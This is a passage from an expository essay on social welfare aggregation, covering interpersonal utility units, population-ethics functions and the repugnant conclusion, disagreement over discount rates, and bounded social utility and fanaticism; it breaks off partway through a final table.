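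A different transfer takes probability from the shared worst prize and raises the chances of all the other prizes in proportion. It leads to adding the logarithms of people's utilities, measured from that prize, which gives the same ranking as multiplying the utilities. Economists call this the Nash social welfare function. The multiplier doesn't affect the ranking, because multiplying Ann's utilities by ten makes every product ten times as large. Among the garden options, only the lawn with the birdbath has a product above zero, but a gamble with a 47 per cent chance of the pond, and otherwise the lawn with the birdbath, has a higher product. Caradonna and Raines prove that in a sufficiently varied society these two kinds of unit and their combinations are the only ones available for expected utility.

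How we measure welfare can affect which policy looks better. In one of their examples, the government can tax either of two goods and raise the same revenue from three households. In a common unit, the tax on the first good does less harm, with a total loss of 0.65 against 0.88. But if we measure each household's welfare by the money it would need at fixed prices, the tax on the second good does less harm, with a total loss of 1.31 against 1.55. No common unit fits those money measures.

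Caradonna and Raines do not claim that their utilities measure what people feel. Two people with the same preferences and a common unit must have the same utilities, except for where zero is set, so Ann and her twin still count equally. Caradonna and Raines accept that when several yardsticks are available, the choice must rest on economic or ethical considerations, which is close to what Robbins thought. *Fair Utilitarianism*, by Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber, makes such a choice. Its axioms, as *Quantifying Inefficiency* explains, support scaling people's utilities so that a little extra at the poverty line is worth the same to everyone.

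### A unit in welfare itself

The twins can differ in welfare if welfare has a unit that does not come from preferences. Hedonists, who think welfare is pleasant experience, can compare the twins' experiences, for example by how similar their brain states are. Those who think welfare consists of goods such as understanding and friendship can compare how much of these each twin has. Greaves and Lederman note that the special difficulty of the preference theory does not arise on either view.

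One way to turn such facts into numbers is to measure welfare as we measure length. If two equal rods laid end to end match a third, the third is twice as long as either. Theorists call this extensive measurement, and Caradonna and Raines cite work by the philosopher Jacob Nebel that applies it to social welfare. A hedonist could measure stretches of experience this way. If an hour of one headache is exactly as bad for Ann as two equally bad hours of a milder one, it is twice as bad as either of those hours, provided that the badness of separate hours adds up. To extend the scale to Ben, we need a common unit, such as a headache that feels the same to both. The hedonist can explain what would make the two headaches equally bad, but we still need evidence that they are, and Ann's and Ben's choices between options do not provide it.

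The resulting numbers need not be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so adding them up can conflict with ex ante Pareto, as in the previous section.

Comparisons can be useful without being exact. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, represents them by a ranking of "psychophysical states" that leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose we can establish only that one unit on Ann's scale is worth between half a unit and two units on Ben's. Then we can't choose between the pond and the lawn with the birdbath. But if one of her units is worth at least two of his, the pond is better, whatever the exact figure.

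## Does adding people add value?

A common unit is enough to add up Ann's and Ben's welfare if both exist whatever we choose. But some decisions, such as whether to have a child or how much to do about climate change, also affect who will exist. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover these decisions, because it concerns a fixed group. In a fixed group, total and average welfare always give the same ranking, since the average is the total divided by a constant. As Greaves points out in *Population axiology*, someone who accepts a sum for fixed populations still has to decide how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people.

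Some of the possible answers need a zero point for welfare as well as a unit, because the choice of zero can change which outcome has the higher total when the number of people varies. For example, two people at welfare 5 have a higher total than three at welfare 3, by 10 to 9, but if we add 3 to everyone's welfare, the three people have the higher total, by 18 to 16. The equal-range rule in the last section can't supply the zero point, because it gives everyone's worst option a utility of 0, however good that option is. Philosophers usually put zero where a life is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, defines this as the welfare of a life with no good or bad components, which for a hedonist would be a life without pleasure or pain.

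### Four functions

Let n be the number of people who ever live, which we assume is finite, and let w̄ be their average welfare. The main candidates are:

- Total: n × w̄.
- Average: w̄.
- Critical-level: n × (w̄ − c), which subtracts a fixed amount c for each person.
- Variable-value: f(n) × w̄, where f rises more and more slowly towards a limit as n grows.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a variable-value function with f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹, where k is between 0 and 1. As n grows, f(n) approaches 1/(1 − k). For small populations this function behaves like the total, and for large ones it behaves like the average.

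In 1984 Derek Parfit described what he called the repugnant conclusion, a consequence of using the total. For any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, although its members' lives would be barely worth living. The table compares two such populations, with c = 5 and k = 0.9.

| Function | 10 billion people at 100 | 2 trillion people at 1 |
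|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Average | 100 | 1 |
| Critical-level | 950 billion | −8 trillion |
| Variable-value | 1,000 | 10 |

The total ranks more than a trillion lives at welfare 1 above the 10 billion excellent lives. Applying an increasing bounded function to the total doesn't change this, because it keeps sure outcomes in the same order. The other three functions avoid the conclusion. However many people have welfare 1, the value of their population is 1 under the average and never above 10 under the variable-value function. Under the critical-level function, each additional person at welfare 1 lowers the population's value.

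### When bad lives come out ahead

Averaging can count adding a person who suffers as an improvement. If a hundred people have welfare −10 and we add someone at −9, the average rises from −10 to about −9.99. Parfit imagined a hell in which tyrants torture nearly everyone and truthfully promise to make any new children suffer slightly less. If we should maximize average welfare, people there ought to have children. Ng's function gives the same result for large populations.

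A utility function can also rank adding people with good lives below adding people with bad ones, which Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion. In his example, one person has welfare 100, and we can add either two people at 1 or one person at −1. He uses this example against Ng's function, but it also works against the average and the critical-level function with c = 5.

| Function | Nobody added | Two people at 1 added | One person at −1 added |
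|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 102 | 99 |
| Average | 100 | 34 | 49.5 |
| Critical-level | 95 | 87 | 89 |
| Variable-value | 100 | 92.1 | 94.1 |

With a positive critical level, no matter how bad and numerous a group of bad lives is, a large enough population with positive welfare below the critical level is worse. If c = 5, a million people at −100 have a value of −105 million, while 27 million people at 1 have a value of −108 million. A larger and better-off population can even be worse than a smaller one, because 100 people at 1 have a value of −400 and 1,000 people at 2 have a value of −3,000.

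Lowering c makes these results less extreme but brings back something close to the repugnant conclusion. With c = 5, a large enough population at welfare 6 is better than any given population of excellent lives. If we raise c until lives just above it are clearly good, many decent lives will fall below it, and adding them will count as bad.

All these functions except the total violate the mere addition principle, which says that adding people with good lives, without affecting anyone else, never makes things worse. The philosopher Theodore Sider found a function that satisfies this principle and also avoids the repugnant conclusion. It counts the best-off person's welfare in full, multiplies the next person's by k, the next by k², and so on. (People with negative welfare have a separate series, starting with the worst off.) With k = 0.9, any number of lives at welfare 1 are together worth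 less than 10. But the function also ranks Ann having 100 and Ben 20, which is worth 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 118, above each having 62, which is worth 117.8, even though the second outcome is more equal and has a higher total. For this reason, Sider didn't endorse the function.

### Arrhenius's theorem

Anyone who accepts mere addition and thinks that a higher total, equally shared, is an improvement can reach the repugnant conclusion in two steps. By mere addition, adding 3 trillion people at 0.5 to the 10 billion people at 100 does not make things worse. The average is now about 0.83. Giving everyone 1 instead is better, because it raises the total and removes the inequality. Therefore, about 3 trillion people at 1 are better than 10 billion at 100.

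Many people respond by giving up mere addition. Arrhenius proved that this isn't enough, because no complete and transitive ranking of populations meets all of these conditions:

- Dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- Addition: if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone else, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are even worse off.
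- Limited priority: for some number q, adding q excellent lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding q + 1 lives barely worth living.
- No repugnant conclusion: some equal population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living.
- No sadistic conclusion: adding people with good lives is never worse than adding people with bad lives.
- No anti-egalitarian conclusion: an equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.

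To see why, suppose that lives at 100 are excellent and lives at 1, 2, 3 and 4 are barely worth living. Let A be a population of excellent lives that is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, and consider five populations:

1. Everyone has 2.
2. A, q more people at 100, and a crowd at 1 that is large enough to bring the average below 2.
3. A, q more people at 100, and one person slightly below 0.
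4. A and q + 1 people at 4.
5. A and a crowd at 3 that is large enough to bring the average below 4.

We can choose the crowds so that populations 1, 2 and 5 are the same size. Population 1 is at least as good as 2, because everyone in it is equally well off and its average welfare is higher. Population 2 is at least as good as 3, because it adds people with good lives instead of one person with a bad life. Population 3 is at least as good as 4 by limited priority.

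Population 4 is also at least as good as population 5. Population 5 would be at least as good if everyone in it had a welfare of 4, and A is at least as good as that changed population, so adding the crowd at 3 to A doesn't improve it. If adding q + 1 people at 4 makes A worse, the addition condition implies that adding the crowd at 3 is at least as bad, so population 4 is at least as good as population 5. If adding them doesn't make A worse, population 4 is at least as good as A and therefore at least as good as population 5.

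But population 5 is better than 1, because everyone in it is better off. Population 1 would therefore be better than itself.

Every function must therefore violate at least one condition. The total function leads to the repugnant conclusion, and Sider's function leads to the anti-egalitarian conclusion. The average, critical-level and variable-value functions lead to the sadistic conclusion. Ranking populations only by their worst-off member violates limited priority.

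### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

Greaves notes that all the known impossibility theorems assume we must avoid the repugnant conclusion or a close relative of it. Someone who accepts all of these conclusions can still rank outcomes by total welfare. *In Defence of Repugnance*, by the philosopher Michael Huemer, argues that our intuition against the repugnant conclusion is a good candidate for revision, because the theories that avoid the conclusion have even more counterintuitive consequences and several factors may distort the intuition. For example, we find it hard to imagine very large numbers, and may not notice how much many small amounts of welfare add up to.

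One of the close relatives is the very repugnant conclusion. Judged by total welfare, 10 billion people at welfare 100 are worse than 10 billion at −100 together with 3 trillion at 1. Arrhenius suggests that we might accept the original conclusion but reject this one by giving more weight to suffering. A fixed extra weight isn't enough. If negative welfare counts ten times as much, 12 trillion lives at 1 make up for the same suffering. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), Arrhenius proves that another set of conditions can't all be met together. These conditions rule out the very repugnant conclusion but not the original one, so accepting only the original doesn't remove the conflict.

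The critical-level function is also a total, but it measures each life's wellbeing from c instead of zero. Broome treats the critical level as the zero point and accepts that enough lives just above it would be better than any given population of excellent lives. How repugnant this is depends on what a life at that level is like. The critical level, at which adding a life leaves the world equally good, may differ from the level at which a life is neutral for the person who lives it.

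### Leaving some populations unranked

Many people think that creating a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. This can't mean that the world is always equally good with or without the extra person. If adding someone at wellbeing level 5 and adding the same person at level 100 were each exactly as good as adding nobody, they would be equally good. But adding the person at level 100 is clearly better.

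We could instead say that some additions leave the new population incomparable with the old one. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* discusses views that replace the single critical level with a range. On one such view, a population is at least as good as another only if its n × (w̄ − c) is at least as high for every c in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 5, the 2 trillion people at 1 score higher than the 10 billion at 100 when c = 0 and lower when c = 5, so the two populations are incomparable.

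This avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it means that the 10 billion excellent lives are not better than the 2 trillion, and that adding two people at 1 is not better than adding one at −1. Incomparability can also mean that a loss to someone who already exists doesn't make the outcome worse. If adding someone at 3 lowers somebody else's welfare by one unit, the change in value ranges from 2 when c = 0 to −3 when c = 5, so the result is not worse.

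Arrhenius's first theorem requires a complete ranking, but his 2011 theorem doesn't, so allowing incompleteness isn't enough to satisfy all the conditions. One condition of the 2011 theorem is that there is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding those bad lives. A critical range from 0 to 5 violates this condition, because adding a large group at welfare 1 is merely incomparable with adding the bad lives.

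Other theories try to keep adding people neutral by making the ranking depend on the available options. For example, we could add up how far each person who exists in an outcome falls short of the highest welfare they could have had, and choose the outcome with the smallest total. Creating a child with welfare 50 is then neutral if the only alternative is to have no child, but bad if we could have given the same child 60. No function that assigns each outcome a fixed value can represent such a theory.

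### People whom no option affects

Real choices always leave some people unaffected, such as those who have already died. In *Why Variable-Population Social Orderings Cannot Escape the Repugnant Conclusion*, Spears and Budolfson (2019) argue that the usual definition of the Repugnant Conclusion leaves these people out for no good reason. Suppose ten people each have welfare −10 whatever we do, and we can add either ten people at 9 each or 10,000 people at one millionth each. Average welfare would be −0.5 in the first case and about −0.01 in the second, so maximizing the average means creating the 10,000 barely good lives, whereas maximizing the total means creating the ten good ones.

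The unaffected people needn't be suffering. If ten trillion people each have a welfare of 0.5, adding 10 billion people at 100 raises the average to 0.60, but adding 100 trillion at 1 raises it to 0.95. Spears and Budolfson prove that cases like this, where adding many people with low welfare beats adding fewer with high welfare, arise for the total, the average and the variable-value function. Under a broader definition, they arise for every function that economists seriously consider. Spears and Budolfson conclude that avoiding the repugnant conclusion can't help us choose between functions. This goes a little too far, because the total favours adding enough people with low positive welfare whatever the welfare of the unaffected people, whereas the average favours it only for some unaffected populations.

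A large unaffected population also makes the functions more alike, as *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows for a wide range of theories. If N people have an average welfare of b whatever we do, adding m people with an average of w changes the overall average by m(w − b)/(N + m). When N is much larger than m, this is roughly proportional to m(w − b), so ranking additions by the average gives almost the same order as a critical-level function with c = b. The critical level then depends on how well off people in the distant past were.

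Spears and Stefánsson argue in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* that the variable-value function has to be closer to total welfare if it is to favour adding people to a population as large as ours. Suppose that 100 billion people ever live, and that adding someone with a tenth of their average welfare should still be an improvement. The limit of f in Ng's function must then be at least about 480 billion. With that limit, a trillion lives at welfare 1 are better than 10 billion at welfare 40.

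*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) states that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. The 29 signatories, who include Ng, Greaves and Broome, do not endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they disagree about why the conclusion shouldn't be decisive. Some distrust intuitions about enormous populations, while others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning independent of the ranking. Their agreement doesn't prove the claim, but the statement also mentions other grounds for choosing a function. For example, someone who accepts separability but rejects mere addition in realistic cases could argue for a critical-level function without considering the repugnant conclusion.

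## Can people who discount differently share one utility function?

The sums in the last three sections left out time. Under Harsanyi's theorem, a group should add up its members' utilities, but the members may disagree about how much weight to give later welfare. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, cite an estimate from Canada that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50 per cent longer than he can, which gives many couples a reason to disagree about saving.

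Suppose Ann and Ben make joint decisions about things they enjoy equally, and give their views equal weight. Each year of delay multiplies the value of welfare by a discount factor of 0.5 for Ann and 0.9 for Ben. If they are offered 10 units of welfare now or 13 in a year, they take the 10, because their average factor is 0.7 and 13 × 0.7 is only 9.1. If they are offered 10 units in ten years or 13 in eleven, they choose the 13, because the average present values are 1.75 and 2.04. But if they average their views in the same way when year ten comes, they will face the first choice again and take the 10, reversing their plan, which neither would do if deciding alone.

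| Years ahead | Ann's weight | Ben's weight | Average | Effective factor for the next year | Ann's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.76 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.590 | 0.311 | 0.88 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.349 | 0.175 | 0.90 | 0.3% |

Ann's weight halves every year while Ben's falls by a tenth, so after ten years almost all the remaining weight is Ben's. Even if Ben had started with only 1 per cent of the total weight, he would have more than Ann after eight years. The average discount factor therefore approaches that of the most patient member.

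The mathematics is the same as for Weitzman's planner, but that planner learned more about the correct rate as time passed. Ann and Ben learn nothing from the passage of time about whose view to follow.

*Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2016) shows that if each person discounts hyperbolically, the group's long-run discount rate is a harmonic mean of the individual rates, not the rate of the most patient member. If two equally weighted people use the discount functions 1/(1 + 0.1t) and 1/(1 + 0.3t), the average eventually behaves like 1/(1 + 0.15t).

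### Why a compromise rate fails

Ann and Ben could avoid reversals by adopting a constant factor of 0.7. But they would then turn down some proposals that both of them favour, such as one that adds 4.7 units this year, takes away 14 next year and adds 10 the year after:

| | This year | Next year | The year after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Ann | 4.7 | −7.0 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Value to Ben | 4.7 | −12.6 | 8.1 | 0.2 |
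| Value with a factor of 0.7 | 4.7 | −9.8 | 4.9 | −0.2 |

The compromise gives the third year a weight of 0.7², or 0.49, but the average of Ann's and Ben's weights is 0.53. The average of two numbers' squares is greater than the square of their average unless the numbers are equal. So no constant factor can reproduce the average of two people's weights if they discount differently and both count toward the average.

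In a related result from 2005, Christian Gollier and Richard Zeckhauser showed that a group whose members share consumption efficiently does not generally have a constant discount rate, as Alcalá (2018) explains in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*. Suppose Ann and Ben share an income of 100 a year and welfare is the logarithm of consumption. If their views start with equal weight, the efficient division gives Ann the shares in the last column of the first table, so she gets 50 this year and 0.3 in year ten. The group's discount rate is an average of its members' rates, weighted by how well each tolerates changes in consumption. With logarithms, this tolerance is proportional to consumption, so Ben's rate counts for more as his share grows.

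In 2011 Stéphane Zuber proved that if each person in a group can have any stream of consumption, the group's preferences can be stationary and respect the Pareto principle only if everyone uses a discounted sum with the same constant rate. Jackson and Yariv showed in a paper published in 2015 that the conflict remains even if everyone has to consume the same stream, which leaves much less room for disagreement. They assume that each member's utility is a discounted sum with a constant factor, and that the group's utility function is smooth. They require the group's preferences to satisfy Koopmans's conditions of stationarity and separability, as well as unanimity, which means that the group prefers one stream to another whenever every member does.

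When members' discount factors differ, only a dictatorship satisfies all three conditions. The group's utility function has to follow one member, or several members with identical preferences, and ignore everyone else.

Voting does not help. Jackson and Yariv show that majority preferences can cycle, as they did over the pond, the lawn and the patio. The member with the middle discount factor does not always decide the vote, because the most and least patient members can both favor a stream with gains and losses in several periods that the middle member opposes, as they did with the proposal above.

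### Weights that change with the date

Jackson and Yariv call a group time-consistent if it satisfies stationarity and separability. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that this definition assumes time invariance, which means that the group ranks future streams the same way whenever it decides. Time invariance and time consistency together imply stationarity, and a group that gives weight to members with different discount factors cannot be stationary. Such a group can therefore be time-invariant or time-consistent, but not both.

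To be time-consistent, the group has to multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor every year, and then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. If Ann and Ben start with equal weights, her weight after τ years is

0.5^τ / (0.5^τ + 0.9^τ)

These are the same percentages as in the last column of the first table. In year ten her weight is 0.3 per cent, so the group values 13 units a year later at about 11.7 and keeps to its plan. Alcalá shows that the same changing weights arise when a group saves, invests and shares its consumption efficiently.

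The drawback is that Ann loses almost all her influence although she is no less impatient than before. Millner and Heal defend this with an example about twins who inherit a fortune at 60 and divide it equally. Ada spends her half quickly, while Bertha saves most of hers. A time-invariant planner who comes back after ten years ignores the past and gives Ada some of Bertha's savings to make the twins equal again. A time-consistent planner leaves Bertha's money alone. Most people would probably agree with the second planner, because Ada has already enjoyed her share.

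This defence is weaker when the group shares everything. Ann's weight depends only on the date, so she loses her influence even if the first ten years brought nothing she wanted. There may also be no natural starting date. In Millner and Heal's other example, a country discovers enough oil to last for generations, and the citizens alive at any time decide how much to extract. Each generation will probably weigh its own members' opinions afresh. Millner and Heal think time invariance describes such decisions better, but they do not claim that it makes the decisions right. One could instead rank the options by the total lifetime welfare of all citizens, past and future. That ranking is time-consistent, but it requires the living to set aside their own views about how much later generations matter.

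The evidence on what groups do is mixed. A 2014 study of household spending rejected the hypothesis that couples act on a single shared discount factor, but found considerable support for weights that change in the way described above. Jackson and Yariv asked people in a laboratory to choose for others with different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal reply that each planner made only one-off choices between fixed streams. Testing whether planners reverse their decisions would require asking them again later.

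### An agent with two goals

The same conflict can arise within a single agent. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that must either work or play at every step. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
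|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But the next step looks exactly like the first, so the agent plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no reward that depends only on the current state and action can avoid this problem in general. The proof assumes that the preferences of the agent and of each goal satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and are dynamically consistent. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent whenever all its goals are, that every goal matters, and that the goals may have any discount factors. If two policies are equally good for work but not for play, the agent must discount the difference between them with play's discount factor, because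 only play distinguishes them. If they are equally good for play but not for work, it must use work's factor instead, so no single factor fits both cases when the two goals discount differently.

The solution is to let the reward depend on the past, as Millner and Heal's weights do. After one step, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work. The agent needs to remember only one extra number for each goal, not its whole history.

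This gives the first step control over all later ones. Pitis thinks this is unacceptable over long periods, because people's preferences change and nobody should be bound for ever by their ancestors' wishes. He proposes "historical discounting", which mixes the updated weights with the original or current ones at every step. In his example, the agent gradually comes to value a break every ten steps instead of constant play. If the updated weights make up 98 per cent of the mixture, the agent plays once, works for 50 steps and then takes its regular breaks. Valued at the first step, this plan is worth 3.198, almost the 3.2 that complete control would give. The agent is then only approximately time-consistent.

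### Asking for less agreement

We could also keep a constant rate and weaken unanimity. Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021), in *Decreasing Impatience*, require unanimity only for comparisons between single rewards on single dates. Together with a form of time consistency and some other standard axioms, this makes the group's discount factor the geometric mean of the members' factors. For Ann and Ben it is √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.67. If both prefer one dated reward to another, so does the group. But the group still rejects the proposal to add 4.7, take away 14 and add 10, which both want. The rule is therefore suitable for choosing when to receive a prize, but not for comparing budgets that affect many years.

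Chambers and colleagues mention that Feng and Ke weakened unanimity in another way in 2018. One such condition applies only when people in every generation agree. Suppose there will always be people like Ann and Ben, who care only about the present and the future. Next year's Ann and Ben would object to the proposal because they would lose 14 units immediately and gain only 10 a year later, so the group may reject it. A constant factor can satisfy this condition, but if today's Ben has any weight, the factor must be at least 0.9. Welfare t years ahead must count for at least Ben's weight times 0.9ᵗ, and a lower factor would eventually give it less. A factor of 0.9 ranks shared streams just as Ben does today. With 0.95, the group would wait a year for 10.8 units, although everyone now alive would rather have 10 immediately.

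A group can also avoid choosing a single rate. According to Dong-Xuan and Bich, in 2018 Chambers and Echenique proposed three rules for combining rates. The first adds up the discounted values with fixed weights, as Ann and Ben did at the start. The second values a stream using the weights least favourable to it, and the third uses the least favourable discount function. A stricter rule ranks one stream above another only if the first is better at every rate being considered. This ranking never reverses, because delaying two streams equally does not change which is better at any constant rate.

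The drawback of this rule is that it leaves many options unranked. Ann prefers 10 units in year ten to 13 in year eleven, and Ben prefers the 13, so the rule permits them to exchange the 10 for the 13. When year ten arrives, it also permits them to exchange the 13 for 9 units at once. They would then have 9 units in year ten instead of 10, which is worse for both of them. To prevent this, they would have to remember that they had given up the 10 units.

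*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) keeps unanimity and stationarity for rewards that arrive at an uncertain time, but gives up expected utility. Suppose a prize is equally likely to arrive now or in ten years. Ann finds this gamble as good as getting the prize for certain in 1.0 years, and Ben finds it as good as getting the prize for certain in 3.7 years. The group can average these two times and treat the gamble as a certain prize in about 2.4 years. If both possible dates are delayed by a year, the average also increases by a year, so a common delay never changes the group's ranking.

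### Planning around later reversals

The last option is to accept that the group will want to change its plans and to allow for this in advance. Foresight alone may not help much. Suppose the agent that can work or play knows that its later selves will make their own choices. Whatever they choose, playing now adds 0.5 and working now adds only 0.3. So unless their choices depend on what it does now, it should play, and so should each of them. The total is again 1.00, although 3.00 was available. To do better, the agent needs a way to bind its later selves, as a couple might do by putting savings into a trust.

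When the present choice changes what is available later, a group can look for an equilibrium, a rule that no later self has a reason to abandon. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (Deng, Yu and Zhang, 2023) studies groups that must decide when to stop a process, such as when to sell an asset. Stopping immediately is always an equilibrium, because a group that expects to stop tomorrow gains nothing by waiting. There may be many other equilibria, and in some cases no equilibrium is best from every starting point.

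*Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (Cao, Guan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a company whose shareholders have different discount rates. A simple rule is to keep all profits until the company's surplus reaches a fixed level, then pay out everything above it. If the planner averages a dividend policy's value across shareholders, exactly one rule of this kind is an equilibrium. In numerical examples, the company keeps a larger surplus when more shareholders are patient. But if the planner averages the logarithms of those values, to give more weight to the shareholders who value the policy least, no rule of this kind is an equilibrium. Each payment changes how much the rest of the policy is worth to each shareholder, and so changes the weight the planner gives to each discount rate.

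## Can a total of many people's welfare be given a bound?

In the last section, a compromise discount rate led Ann and Ben to reject a proposal that both of them wanted. A bound on social utility can have the same effect even when everyone has the same preferences. Suppose a government adds up everyone's welfare and gives a total of x the utility f(x) = x/(1 + x), which never reaches 1. It can give each of 100 people a welfare of 1, or let them share a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of 2 each and otherwise nothing. Each person wants to maximise their own expected welfare, so they all prefer the gamble, which gives each an expected welfare of 1.2. But a total of 100 already has a utility of about 0.99, and a total of 200 raises that only to about 0.995. The gamble therefore has an expected utility of about 0.60, and the government rejects it.

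### Overruling everyone

This choice violates ex ante Pareto. The prioritarian who overruled Ann and Ben could at least say that one of them was certain to end up badly off. The government can't say this, because in every outcome all 100 people are as well off as each other.

It might answer that people ought to be more cautious. If each person's utility were w/(1 + w), where w is their own welfare, they would refuse the gamble too, by 0.5 to 0.4. But this removes the conflict only in this case. Suppose the government can either toss a fair coin to decide whether Ann or Ben gets a welfare of 1, or arrange a 60 per cent chance that both get it. The shared chance is better for each of them, however cautious they are, because it gives each a 60 per cent chance of the same good instead of a 50 per cent chance. The coin toss guarantees a total of 1, which has a utility of 0.5. The shared chance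 has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, so the government tosses the coin.

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) shows that bounded theories of choice, combined with an additive view of how good outcomes are, prescribe prospects that are better for nobody and worse for some. Harsanyi's theorem explains why, because it requires social utility to be a sum with a separate term for each person. A given gain to Ann must therefore add the same amount however well off Ben is. If social utility is a curved function of total welfare, that amount depends on Ben's welfare. Only a linear function avoids this, and an increasing linear function has no upper bound. Kosonen finds the result puzzling because there are strong arguments both for ranking outcomes by total welfare and for maximising expected utility, and the usual axioms for expected utility imply a bound.

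Giving up expected utility for society would not help much. According to Pietro Cibinel, ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance, together with some weak assumptions, require society to add up individual utilities. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that a social utility function that nearly satisfies the Pareto conditions must stay close to a weighted sum of people's utilities. If that sum can grow without limit, a bounded function will eventually fall far below it, so it cannot nearly satisfy those conditions.

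One could also question ex ante Pareto. In *The ex ante pareto principle*, Mahtani (2017) argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we pick that person out, and that the principle gives inconsistent results unless we restrict how we do this. In the coin toss, Ann and Ben each have an even chance of the good, but "the winner" is certain to get it. The shared chance is therefore better for both Ann and Ben but worse for the winner. This may excuse the government's choice of the coin toss, but it does not excuse the refusal of the gamble, because all 100 people get the same amount however we pick them out.

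### Research in Egyptology

The government's choice also depends on people it cannot affect. If people in the distant past had a total welfare of 10,000, the same function would favour the gamble, because it is almost straight between 10,000 and 10,200. The function f(x) = x/(1 + |x|), which lies between −1 and 1 and also covers negative totals, shows the effect with smaller numbers. The table compares a sure gain of 1 with a 60 per cent chance of 3.

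| Welfare in the distant past | Expected utility of sure 1 | Expected utility of 60% chance of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.900 | −0.889 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.921 |

The gamble has higher expected welfare than the alternative (1.8 versus 1), and it ranks lower only when the past total is close to zero, where the curve bends most sharply.

Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit used an objection of this kind against maximising average welfare. If average welfare is what matters, whether we should have a child can depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were, and Parfit thought it absurd that research in Egyptology could bear on that decision. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, extends the objection to choices under risk. He defends Background Independence, the principle that adding the same amount of welfare to every outcome of two options never changes which is better.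 He also thinks that the ranking should stay the same if we multiply every outcome by the same number, since this is like adding identical copies of everybody. The bounded function violates this second principle too. With no past welfare, the sure 1 beats the 60 per cent chance of 3, but if we divide both prizes by ten, the gamble has the higher expected utility, 0.138 against 0.091.

The problem in the table's example does not arise for exponential functions. With the function 1 − exp(−x/100) from the third section, adding b to every outcome multiplies the distance of each outcome's utility from the limit by exp(−b/100), which leaves the ranking unchanged. But this function is bounded only above. A total of −1,000 has a utility of about −22,000, and a total of −3,000 has a utility of about −10 trillion. If x is measured in years, someone with this function would choose 1,000 years of suffering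 for certain over a one-in-a-million chance of 3,000 years.

In *On two arguments for fanaticism* (2023), Russell proves that the problem is general. He assumes Background Independence and the sure-thing principle for finitely many cases, and he also assumes that changes elsewhere can always make up for a gain or loss in one place. With some modest further assumptions, these imply that we must either be fanatical about gains or hold that a tiny chance of a large enough loss is worse than any sure loss.

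The conflict is even more direct if unaffected people must also be irrelevant when we are uncertain about them. Suppose one option has a 99 per cent chance of creating a million happy lives, and another creates 1,000 in the remaining 1 per cent of cases. The first is clearly better. Now suppose that, whichever option we choose, a distant galaxy contains 1,000 happy lives in exactly those 99 per cent of cases. Counting everyone, the first option now gives a 99 per cent chance of 1,001,000 lives, and the second gives 1,000 for certain. If the galaxy is irrelevant, the first must still be better. But with our bounded function, 1,000 lives for certain have a utility of 0.999, and a 99 per cent chance of any number of lives is worth less than 0.99. This argument comes from Beckstead and Thomas, who reach fanaticism by repeating the step with smaller and smaller probabilities.

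### Research in Indology

Wilkinson has a second argument, aimed at people who accept Background Independence but reject fanaticism. Suppose a woman never judges a 10 per cent chance of gaining welfare to be better than a sure gain of 1, however large the possible gain, and no fixed amount of past welfare changes her mind. But she doesn't know how much welfare there was in the Bronze Age cities of the Indus Valley. She thinks it could be any whole number n, positive or negative, with probability proportional to 0.95 to the power |n|. The table shows how likely the overall total is to reach various levels if the 10 per cent chance is for a gain of 30.

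| Overall total of at least | Probability with sure 1 | Probability with 10% chance of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| −9 | 70.8% | 71.7% |
| 1 | 51.3% | 52.7% |
| 11 | 30.7% | 34.4% |

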